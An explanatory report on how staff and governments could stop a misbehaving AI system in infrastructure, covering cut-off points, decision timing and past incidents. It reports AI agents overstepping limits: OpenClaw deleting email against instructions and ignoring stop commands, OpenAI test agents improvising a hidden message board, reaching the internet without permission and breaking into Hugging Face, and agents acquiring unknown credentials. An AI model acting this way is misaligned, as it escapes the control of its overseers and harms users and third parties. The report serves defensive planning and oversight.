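# Will anyone still know how to shut down a misbehaving AI system?

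## What shutting down an AI system in use involves

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it so that it produces no more outputs and takes no more actions. Organizations now use AI systems to dose drinking water, adjust valves in chemical plants, check maintenance plans for power grids and analyse military intelligence. When such a system misbehaves, somebody has to stop it and keep the service going without it. It is unclear whether people will still know how to do that after years in which the AI has mostly worked and they have had little reason to switch it off.

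A written shutdown procedure does not ensure that staff can shut down an AI system. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies advise infrastructure companies to work out how to bypass or replace an AI system and to include this in their incident plans. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Even if a company follows the planning advice, its procedure may name a control that no longer works, and the person using it may be unsure of their authority to act or may never have run the plant by hand.

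*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or acting on the web.

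An AI system in use usually involves two organizations. The provider makes or hosts the model. The operator, such as a water utility, runs the service that uses the model and employs the staff on duty. The operator can therefore shut down its own AI system while the provider's other customers keep using the same model.

### Equipment, permission and ability

"We can switch it off" may mean that equipment exists to stop the system, that somebody has permission to use that equipment, or that a person on duty can stop the system under pressure and deal with the consequences. People often confuse these claims. A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, shows how some can be true without the others.

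ENEOS Materials makes butadiene there, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had never controlled two valves on one distillation column well, so staff adjusted them by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The engineering company Yokogawa trained an AI on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. For six months staff reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In January 2022 the AI began setting the valves directly, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

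The plant has the equipment to stop the AI. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* were confident that "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (the DCS is the plant's ordinary control system). But one of them recalled that during the first 35-day run, several colleagues phoned to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Whether they wanted permission or only reassurance, they asked before acting, and the run ended without a single manual takeover.

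Staff must also be able to take over from the AI. "Normal DCS operation" never automated those two valves, so going back to it means staff must again adjust them every 15 minutes. Anyone who joined the team after 2022 may never have done that job for real. Both accounts of the plant come from Yokogawa or from coverage it sponsored, so their praise of the AI should be treated with some caution. The phone calls are easier to believe, because reporting them doesn't help Yokogawa sell the system.

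The stop control worked at Yokkaichi, but in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had trouble stopping an AI agent. She had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during "context compaction", the shortening of a long conversation so that it fits in the model's working memory. Her repeated commands to stop, which reached the agent only as further messages, had no effect. Fortune (2026) reported that she could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. She ended it there by killing every process on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue needed nobody's permission and knew more about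 AI than nearly any user, but she had no working stop control within reach.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security risks from advanced AI in infrastructure, makes a related distinction between control authority (who or what controls the outcome) and response capacity (whether the organization can detect a failure, contain it and recover). In its worked example, an AI assistant at a power transmission company recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and someone under time pressure accepts it. One thing that then hampers the response is uncertainty over which problems are the vendor's responsibility and which are the company's. Even if a contract settles that question, the company might have nobody on the night shift who can carry out the response.

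### Five steps

Stopping an AI system that a service uses takes five steps, and a failure at any one of them can spoil the rest.

1. Notice. A person or an instrument has to detect that the system is misbehaving. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff become aware of them.
2. Decide. Somebody has to judge that stopping the AI is better than leaving it on, often with poor information, and has to have the authority to say so.
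3. Cut off. Staff can shut the system down, or they can isolate it, which means leaving it running but cutting its access to networks, accounts or equipment. The step is over when somebody has confirmed that the system can no longer act. The time from the start of the misbehaviour to that confirmation is the *time to stop*.
4. Run without the AI. The service needs a fallback, meaning people or simpler automation that can carry it while the AI is off. Some equipment can go to a safe state, a condition in which staff can leave it without causing harm. A city's water supply has to keep flowing. The time from switching the AI off to running the service stably without it is the *time to manual control*.
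5. Restart. Staff have to find out what went wrong, satisfy themselves that it will not recur, and hand control back without upsetting a service that has by then settled into another way of running.

Yue noticed, decided and cut the agent off by herself. After that she had nothing to keep running, because an inbox can wait.

### Why an embedded system is different from a chatbot

Closing a chatbot is about as easy as closing any other program. The user loses a convenience and does the task another way or later. An embedded AI system is one that a working service depends on, so switching it off changes how the service runs.

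The US Defense Department ran into this difference in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over limits on military use. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately but gave the Pentagon, where it was already part of military platforms, six months. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes an official who told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, a task Claude had done before. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained many workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir faced rebuilding parts of the software. A contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take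 12 to 18 months. Scientific American also reported that staff would have to remove the Pentagon's integrations piece by piece.

In September, Defense Department officials still expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department did stop using Claude, but more than a month late, according to *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026), whose headline adds that nobody had explained the delay. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to the fact that Claude was built into several systems.

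This was a contract dispute, not an emergency. Some staff delayed in the hope of a settlement, and the department was replacing Claude with other AI, which takes longer than switching it off. So the seven months or so are not an estimate of how fast the Pentagon could have cut Claude off in an emergency. They are better evidence of how much work comes to depend on an AI system once people have built their routines around it. Staff have to take over that work whether the switch-off takes months or seconds.

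### Where AI sits in infrastructure

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers commonly sort this technology into layers using the Purdue model, and CISA classifies established and potential uses of AI by the same layers.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
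|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators that move equipment | Readings that train AI models or reveal deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that balance loads, spot anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and control screens for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to control-room staff |
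| 4–5 | Business networks and offices | Language models and agents for office workflows, detection of cyber threats |

CISA says predictive machine learning is typical of levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, of levels 4 and 5. A system's level does not show how hard it is to stop, which depends more on whether the AI advises or acts. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs to proceed, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and may override. Staff who must approve every action can halt the AI's influence by withholding approval, but if they may only override, the AI keeps acting until somebody intervenes.

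The AI at K-water, South Korea's public water company, acts as the Yokkaichi AI does, but on a much larger scale. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone treatment. The algorithms analyse the water every one to five minutes and then set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. Another part of the system chooses which pumps to run. Before this, staff worked out the chemical dose from laboratory tests, reference tables and experience, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. According to Shin, the programme includes 43 plants.

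The first of them, at Hwaseong, can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), which covers a visit by waterworks officials from several Asian cities, says the plant has 25 staff, working two shifts in teams of four, and describes human involvement in the AI-calculated dosing as minimal. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a background note from an infrastructure certification scheme, also lists automated dosing and real-time pump scheduling among the contractors' work. If the AI stopped during a storm, a team of four might have to return to a method that K-water considers too slow for sudden changes in the water.

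An AI system that only advises can still become hard to do without. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States, uses AI agents to help review the requests that power companies must submit before taking a generator or a line out of service. Khuhro, who works for the agents' vendor, counts more than 500 new generator requests and 200 transmission requests a day in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* also describes a highly manual task that occupies hundreds of employees every day. The agents now go through the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies, while human reviewers keep the final say. Switching the agents off would not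 cut the power, but by morning staff would again have hours of checking to do.

Some advisory tools are meant for use closer to a crisis. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, presents eGridGPT, an assistant that interprets data and makes recommendations to control-room staff. One intended use is helping staff handle the flood of alarms, which the slides put at 1,000 an hour.

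### An invented example: a city water utility

This water utility is invented, but all its technology is plausible. It supplies a city of 300,000 people from one treatment plant. Pumps lift the water into hilltop tanks, which hold less than a day's supply. Two people staff the control room at night.

Someone at a waterworks has to decide every day which pumps to run and how high to fill each tank, as *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of US practice, notes. At the invented utility, a cloud-hosted AI now makes those decisions. Every 15 minutes it sends the pumps a new schedule based on expected water demand and the price of electricity. An AI agent in the control room groups alarms that seem to share a cause, ranks the alarms and sets minor ones aside. Chandrasekeran (2025), in *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities*, a paper for the International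 Water Association, describes both jobs as uses for AI agents. The utility is the operator, and the provider is a software company in another city that hosts the models behind both systems.

The pump AI operates equipment directly. The alarm agent sets the order in which staff see alarms, so a sorting mistake can hide the first sign that a pump schedule has gone wrong, even though the agent operates no equipment and nominally only advises.

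Suppose that one night the pump schedule lets the tanks run down while the agent files the low-water alarms as routine. The two people on duty have to recognize that the agent has misfiled the alarms, decide whether they may overrule a system that has saved the utility money for three years, and disconnect it from the pumps, which they can do with a switch. Then they have to decide for themselves which pumps to run, with the tanks already low and the morning demand a few hours away.

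## Where an AI system can be cut off, and who controls each point

The switch at the hypothetical water utility cuts the AI off from the pumps, but the AI keeps running in a data centre in another city. Somebody else could stop it there, and people could also interrupt it at several points between the data centre and the pumps. Different organizations control those points, and interrupting the AI at most of them would also stop things that were working properly.

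*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls the places where an AI system can be cut off "intervention levels". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the AI's developer nor its legal owner. An intervention owner can usually choose between a narrow measure and a broad one. On a network, for example, the owner can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and in a data centre the owner can shut down anything from one chip to the whole building.

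Some US lawmakers want officials to have the power to order such a shutdown. Before giving the order, an official would need to know where the trouble is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Night-shift staff at a waterworks have to answer the same questions with less help.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arrange the possible measures as a ladder with six rungs:

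1. detecting and monitoring the system's behaviour;
2. voluntarily disconnecting it from networks and revoking its credentials;
3. shutting down the model;
4. shutting down the facility where it runs;
5. compelling network companies to disconnect it;
6. cutting off its grid electricity.

The last rung is the most disruptive and the least precise. Colgan and colleagues designed the ladder for a government facing an AI that has escaped its users' control. The organization using the AI appears only on the first rung, as one of the parties that should notice the problem. The ladder therefore leaves out the utility's switch, which may be the best measure available for a system that controls pumps.

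### The agent's permissions and credentials

An AI agent acts through accounts and connections to equipment. It gets access to these with credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, which the operator usually issues and can revoke. Revoking the credentials isolates the agent without shutting it down. The agent can then no longer open a mailbox or operate a pump, for example.

Isolation at this point has the large advantage of working wherever the model runs, even if the provider doesn't respond. It can also be very narrow if the operator set up the accounts carefully. But if the agent shares an account with the billing software, revoking that account stops the billing too.

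Revoking an agent's credentials fails if the agent has another way in. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent may hold credentials that no human knows about, and they see signs that some agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Some digital keys also keep working until they expire, even after someone has withdrawn the permission behind them. Revoking a credential doesn't take back commands the agent has already sent, so a pump controller that has accepted a schedule may well keep following it.

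### The software that runs the agent

A separate program, often called a harness, sends the model instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. Summer Yue finally cut off OpenClaw at the harness.

Whoever runs the machine hosting the harness controls this point. That may be the operator or, if the operator rents a finished product, the software company that sells it. Stopping the harness ends everything the agent was doing, including half-finished tasks, so staff then have to work out which changes went through.

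A second copy of the harness may be running elsewhere. On many servers, a supervising program restarts anything that stops unexpectedly, so staff who kill the agent without knowing this may see it return within seconds. The control may also be out of reach, as Yue's was at first.

### The provider's model service

Many organizations have no copy of the model they use. Their software sends each request over the internet to the provider's service, which returns the model's output. The provider can suspend one customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. Either way, the customer's agent keeps its harness and credentials but loses the model that directs it. Withdrawing the model also cuts off customers whose systems were behaving well.

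Anthropic did this to two of its models in June 2026. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, and the next day the administration told Anthropic to fix it or take the models off the market.

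The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source familiar with Anthropic said there was a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security threat. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the government's version, that officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate and its chief executive refused.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an export control that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

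Anthropic posted its notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, about three and a half hours after receiving the order. The time comes from two outage trackers that copied the notice, Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) and IsDown (2026). Anthropic could not cut off every user alone, because some customers reached the models through cloud companies. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported Amazon Web Services' announcement that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions. Amazon posted its own notice at 9:26 pm, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). At about 11 pm Notion, which makes a workplace app, announced that it had disabled Fable 5 in its product (Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). Access may have ended somewhat before or after each notice, but the suspension seems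 to have taken an evening and the work of at least three companies.

Customers lost two models and kept the rest, including Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said UK hospitals had been using it. But the model had been public for less than four days, so hardly anyone can have built an essential service around it, and those who had could try moving to an older Anthropic model. Losing a model they had used for three years would be much harder for customers to cope with.

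Access took far longer to restore than to remove. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Counting from the evening of the suspension, the gap lasted between 18 and 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had to re-enable the models separately on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It had also added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

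So a provider can centrally shut off a model within hours, even when it is in use around the world. But conditions in this case were close to ideal. Anthropic complied with the order, which it publicly called a misunderstanding. All customer requests went to servers controlled by Anthropic or a cooperative business partner. And the problem was a trick that users could play on the model, so nobody had to stop an AI that was already doing damage.

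A developer has much less control over a model that somebody else runs. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model for private use, trains it further and runs it on rented hardware. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the resulting agent. The developer has even less control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then download and run the model. The developer can close its own service but cannot recall the copies.

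Finding the copies would also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to stop a model everywhere, but less so for a waterworks, which only has to stop the model from operating its own pumps.

### The host machines

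Models run on servers in data centres, which the provider may own or rent. The company that runs the data centre can turn the servers off, which also stops any other customers' programs running on them.

Turning off one server may do little to stop an AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Cloud software commonly moves work to other machines when some fail. Customers pay for that reliability, but it also makes the work harder to stop deliberately.

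AI companies are therefore trying to automate this part of the job. After AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI overhauled its response system. Its goal, according to Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could help on machines that OpenAI controls, but they would not stop a model running on someone else's.

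If the data centre belongs to another company, that company has to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues list the ways it might not: it may be unwilling, it may be unreachable, or an intruder may have compromised its systems. A court order could overcome unwillingness, but getting one takes time.

### The network

People can cut a network connection at either end. A plant operator can unplug its own internet link, which stops a cloud-hosted AI from reaching the plant but also cuts off email, cloud backups and remote maintenance. This doesn't affect an AI running on a computer inside the plant, so staff would have to disconnect that computer from the plant's internal network.

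Cutting a data centre off from the internet is much harder. A government would have to deal with the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the firm that rents out space in the building. If it missed a single path, the AI could still communicate. The legal powers for compelling all these companies are, in the Brown paper's words, "ill-suited, untested, or both".

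The CSET paper proposes choosing where to cut off a system based on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that person's internet address or access to the service. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several broader measures may be needed at once, and the companies that control them would have to coordinate.

### The building's power

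Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting the electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally.

To cut power to an AI system, officials would first have to find the data centre running it. Then they would need a power company or grid operator to disconnect it, but nobody has clearly established the legal powers for this. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Disconnection might not stop the AI anyway, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop".

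Their argument is about a moderate emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify and no developer can shut it down. They accept that in a catastrophe people might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. They also leave out agents that can move to other computers faster than anyone can issue an order. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop such agents. A capable system that resisted being shut down could make several cut-off points fail at once.

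This finding applies only to officials who want to switch off a company's data centre without its help. A company that wants its own machines off can shut them down and leave the backup generators off too. The June suspension was similarly quick because the government sent a letter to the company that could turn the system off, and the company obeyed. How fast an outsider can stop an AI seems to depend less on which cut-off point they choose than on whether the owner of that point cooperates.

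Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. A company's emergency plan can have the same gap if it names the manager who may order a shutdown but not the person who has the password.

### When the tools for stopping a system depend on it

A company may be unable to reach a switch it controls if the tools people need to stop or repair a system rely on that same system. This problem is known as circular dependence. Two large outages, neither involving AI, show how long it can delay a repair.

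On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres instead. A checking program should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, and they did. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours.

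The engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely, because the normal network and the backup route were both down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had failed along with the address servers. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where they lost more time because security measures against intruders made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter.

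The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter from some routers, and a flood of routing data overwhelmed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost phone or internet service, most of them for about a day, and many people could not reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers managed their equipment over a network that itself depended on the failed core, so they lost access to the routers and to the error logs that would have helped them find the cause. Many also used Rogers phones, so they had trouble calling each other. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

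Both companies employed experts, and nobody seems to have doubted their authority to act, but the experts lost hours because they could not get to the equipment or talk to one another. They were trying to restore a network, not stop an AI, but anyone who has to stop an AI also needs access to it.

Organizations can easily create the same kind of dependence around an AI system by accident. An engineer on call may log in through the internet link that the emergency plan tells staff to unplug. The shutdown instructions may be stored in an online library that staff search with an AI assistant. A provider's automation can have the same weakness. Axios describes OpenAI's system as using an AI to monitor other AI. If a monitor shared servers with the agents it was watching, one fault could disable the monitor and leave some of the agents running.

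These links accumulate because each one saves somebody effort day to day. An organization may discover them only when it tries to work without the system, as Facebook and Rogers did.

### What the night shift at the water utility can reach

The invented utility can illustrate which of these points a night shift could reach as the tanks run down. Suppose the harness for each AI system runs on a server at the plant, and the provider rents its machines from a cloud company. Suppose also that the utility's IT staff work during the day, with one on call at night.

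| Point | Who controls it | Can the two people on duty use it? | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's permission to command the pumps | The utility | Yes, with the control-room switch | Nothing, but the pumps may follow the last schedule until someone changes it |
| The software that runs the two systems | The utility's IT staff | Only through the person on call | Any other programs on that server, if they shut down the whole machine |
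| The model service | The provider | Only by phone, if someone answers | Other customers' systems, if the provider withdraws the whole model |
| The host machines | The cloud company | No | Other companies' programs |
| The network | The utility at its own end, telecoms companies beyond it | Yes, by unplugging the plant's internet link | Remote access, email and internet phones |
| The data centre's power | The data centre and its power company | No | Everything in the building, once the backup power runs out |

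The two people on the night shift can reach two of the six points without help, both inside the plant. The other four hardly matter in this emergency, because the workers only have to keep bad schedules away from the pumps. The switch does that whether the model is a commercial one in the cloud or an open-weight copy on a computer in the plant. They don't have to find the data centre or decide whether the fault lies in the model, the demand forecast or the harness.

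The switch has no effect on the alarm agent, which will go on misfiling alarms while the staff try to refill the tanks. The staff could stop it by unplugging the internet link, since the provider hosts the models behind both systems. But when the agent's software loses its model, it might freeze the screen at the last sorted list instead of showing every alarm. Unplugging the link would also lock out the engineer on call, who logs in from home over it and is the only person within reach who knows the software. If the control-room telephone runs over the internet, the staff could not call the engineer to explain. It would be wiser to use the switch first, then call the engineer before unplugging the link.

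Then the staff have to confirm that the switch worked. The AI sends a new schedule every 15 minutes, so it may take that long to be sure no more are getting through. They can't rely on a quiet alarm screen, because the alarm agent controls what appears near the top. They have to look at the pump controller and read the tank levels directly.

The provider can cut off the AI at a time the utility didn't choose. If the pump AI had depended on Fable 5, its schedules might have stopped arriving one Friday evening in June, when two people were on duty and nothing was wrong at the plant.

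## Deciding to stop, by human judgement or automatic trip

The night shift at the hypothetical water utility can use its switch in seconds, but hours may pass before they do, because they first have to notice a problem and agree to act.

### Adding up the time to stop

The time to stop has five parts:

*time to stop = noticing + deciding + reaching the control + acting + confirming*

Whether the total is too long depends on the time to serious harm, counted from the same moment. The difference between the two is the time staff have left to rescue the service:

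*time left = time to serious harm − time to stop*

Suppose the first bad pump schedule arrives at 1 am and, without intervention, the taps in the higher districts run dry at 6 am, when people get up and demand rises. The time to serious harm is then 300 minutes. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Part | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The alarm agent files the low-water alarms as routine until a worker happens to read the tank gauges | 150 |
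| Deciding | The two people on duty disagree, then phone a manager, who is asleep | 40 |
| Reaching the control | One of them crosses the room and unlocks the switch cover | 2 |
| Acting | They turn the switch and clear the last schedule | 1 |
| Confirming | They wait 15 minutes to check that no new schedule gets through | 15 |
| Total | | 208 |

That leaves 92 minutes. If it takes two hours to put enough water back in the tanks, part of the city will still lose its supply even though the staff have stopped the AI. A better switch could save them three minutes at most. Permission to act without phoning the manager might save half an hour, and a low-water alarm that bypasses the alarm agent could save two hours.

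The formula holds only if the first attempt works. If it fails, staff have to decide, reach, act and confirm again while the misbehaviour continues. A failed attempt can also make the misbehaviour worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the market malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but the staff had to stop an automated system whose behaviour they didn't understand.

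The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The function had once counted completed trades so that it could stop when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares, and 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades.

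Knight could have noticed the error before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming it, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

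So people at Knight knew early on that something was wrong. The program stayed connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The new code was an obvious possible cause, but the old function was still on those servers, and with the new code gone, incoming orders triggered it there too.

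Knight's staff could have disconnected the program without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they tried to fix the fault, as engineers normally do.

### Waiting for an order near Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to other platforms, including Claymore and Tartan. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988 an explosion wrecked its control room and cut its communications. The fires that followed killed 167 people.

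Oil from the Claymore and Tartan platforms normally joined Piper Alpha's oil on its way to shore. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that a valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other two platforms flowed backwards onto the burning platform and fed a fire around the gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 22:20. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

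The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), condensed from the report of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, says that managers on the other platforms knew Piper Alpha had a problem but not how bad it was. They assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. According to BTW Media, a less authoritative source, the manager of Claymore, one of those platforms, kept producing while checking pressures and waiting for clearer authority, although staff urged a shutdown. Cullen found that Claymore should have stopped earlier, at the latest when the scale of the first gas-pipe rupture was evident.

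Claymore's manager controlled the platform's production and eventually stopped it, but seems not to have clearly understood that one platform should stop without waiting for orders when another is on fire. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, nobody had trained the platform managers for an emergency on a neighbouring platform, and Piper Alpha had held no full-scale shutdown drill in the previous three years.

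Stopping sooner might not have saved Piper Alpha, because the pipelines already held a great deal of gas and the other platforms could not have released it fast enough to matter. But Cullen thought that stopping the oil before 22:20 would probably have delayed the first rupture, and was less sure about the effect of stopping later, according to *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a study of accidents by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The managers therefore had about 20 minutes in which a decision to stop was most likely to help, but they took about 40 and 60 minutes to decide.

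They were waiting for an instruction that the damaged platform could not send. A company can easily make the same mistake with an AI system, for example by requiring the night shift to get the provider's agreement before disconnecting it. If the fault has also cut the phone line, the staff will hear nothing and may assume they should carry on.

### Settling the decision in advance

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 2026 OpenAI had about two weeks between a warning and the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious scanning inside the company's research network. They traced it to AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, which had improvised a message board for themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents in these tests broke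 into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later got out through a different flaw. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That information never reached the leaders who handled a related security incident in July, so they did not know how significant the activity was.

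Since the June test, OpenAI has changed the default from letting an activity continue to pausing it. After receiving an alert, its on-call teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The water utility could write a similar rule requiring staff to turn off the pump AI if a tank falls below half full at night and nobody can explain why within ten minutes. Staff should read the tank level from a gauge that doesn't depend on either AI system. A comparable rule at Knight might have required staff to disconnect the order program once unexplained positions passed a certain sum.

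Someone on duty also needs the authority to apply the rule without asking anyone. The utility could let either night worker stop the AI but require a manager's approval to switch it back on. A mistaken restart can do more damage than a mistaken stop, and a restart can usually wait until morning. OpenAI says it will clarify who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems or restore them.

Staff who have the authority may still hesitate if they expect trouble for using it wrongly. A simple calculation shows how often they should expect to be wrong. Stopping is worthwhile if

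*chance of serious harm × cost of that harm > cost of stopping*

where the chance is that of harm which stopping would prevent. Suppose a needless stop costs the utility $2,000 in electricity and overtime, and a night without water costs the city $2 million. Then the staff should stop the AI whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. If they follow this rule, many of their stops, perhaps nearly all, will turn out to have been unnecessary.

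A worker may weigh the decision quite differently. The worker is blamed for the cost of a needless stop, while waiting usually has no consequences because most alarms are false. Even at Yokkaichi, where stopping the AI was easy, staff phoned to ask first. If managers demand an explanation for every false alarm, staff will learn to wait. The utility therefore has to protect people who stop the AI in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong.

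How much disruption a stop causes also depends on how well the staff can manage without the AI. A team that runs the pumps by hand every month faces little disruption, but a team that has never done it may cause an outage just by trying, so it has good reason to hesitate. A loss of manual skill can therefore delay the decision to stop, as well as make operations worse afterwards.

### The case for leaving it to a machine

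If people are this slow, perhaps they shouldn't make the decision. An automatic trip is a device or program that stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit. It nearly eliminates the time needed to decide, reach the control and act. It works the same way at 3 am as at noon, and fear of blame doesn't delay it.

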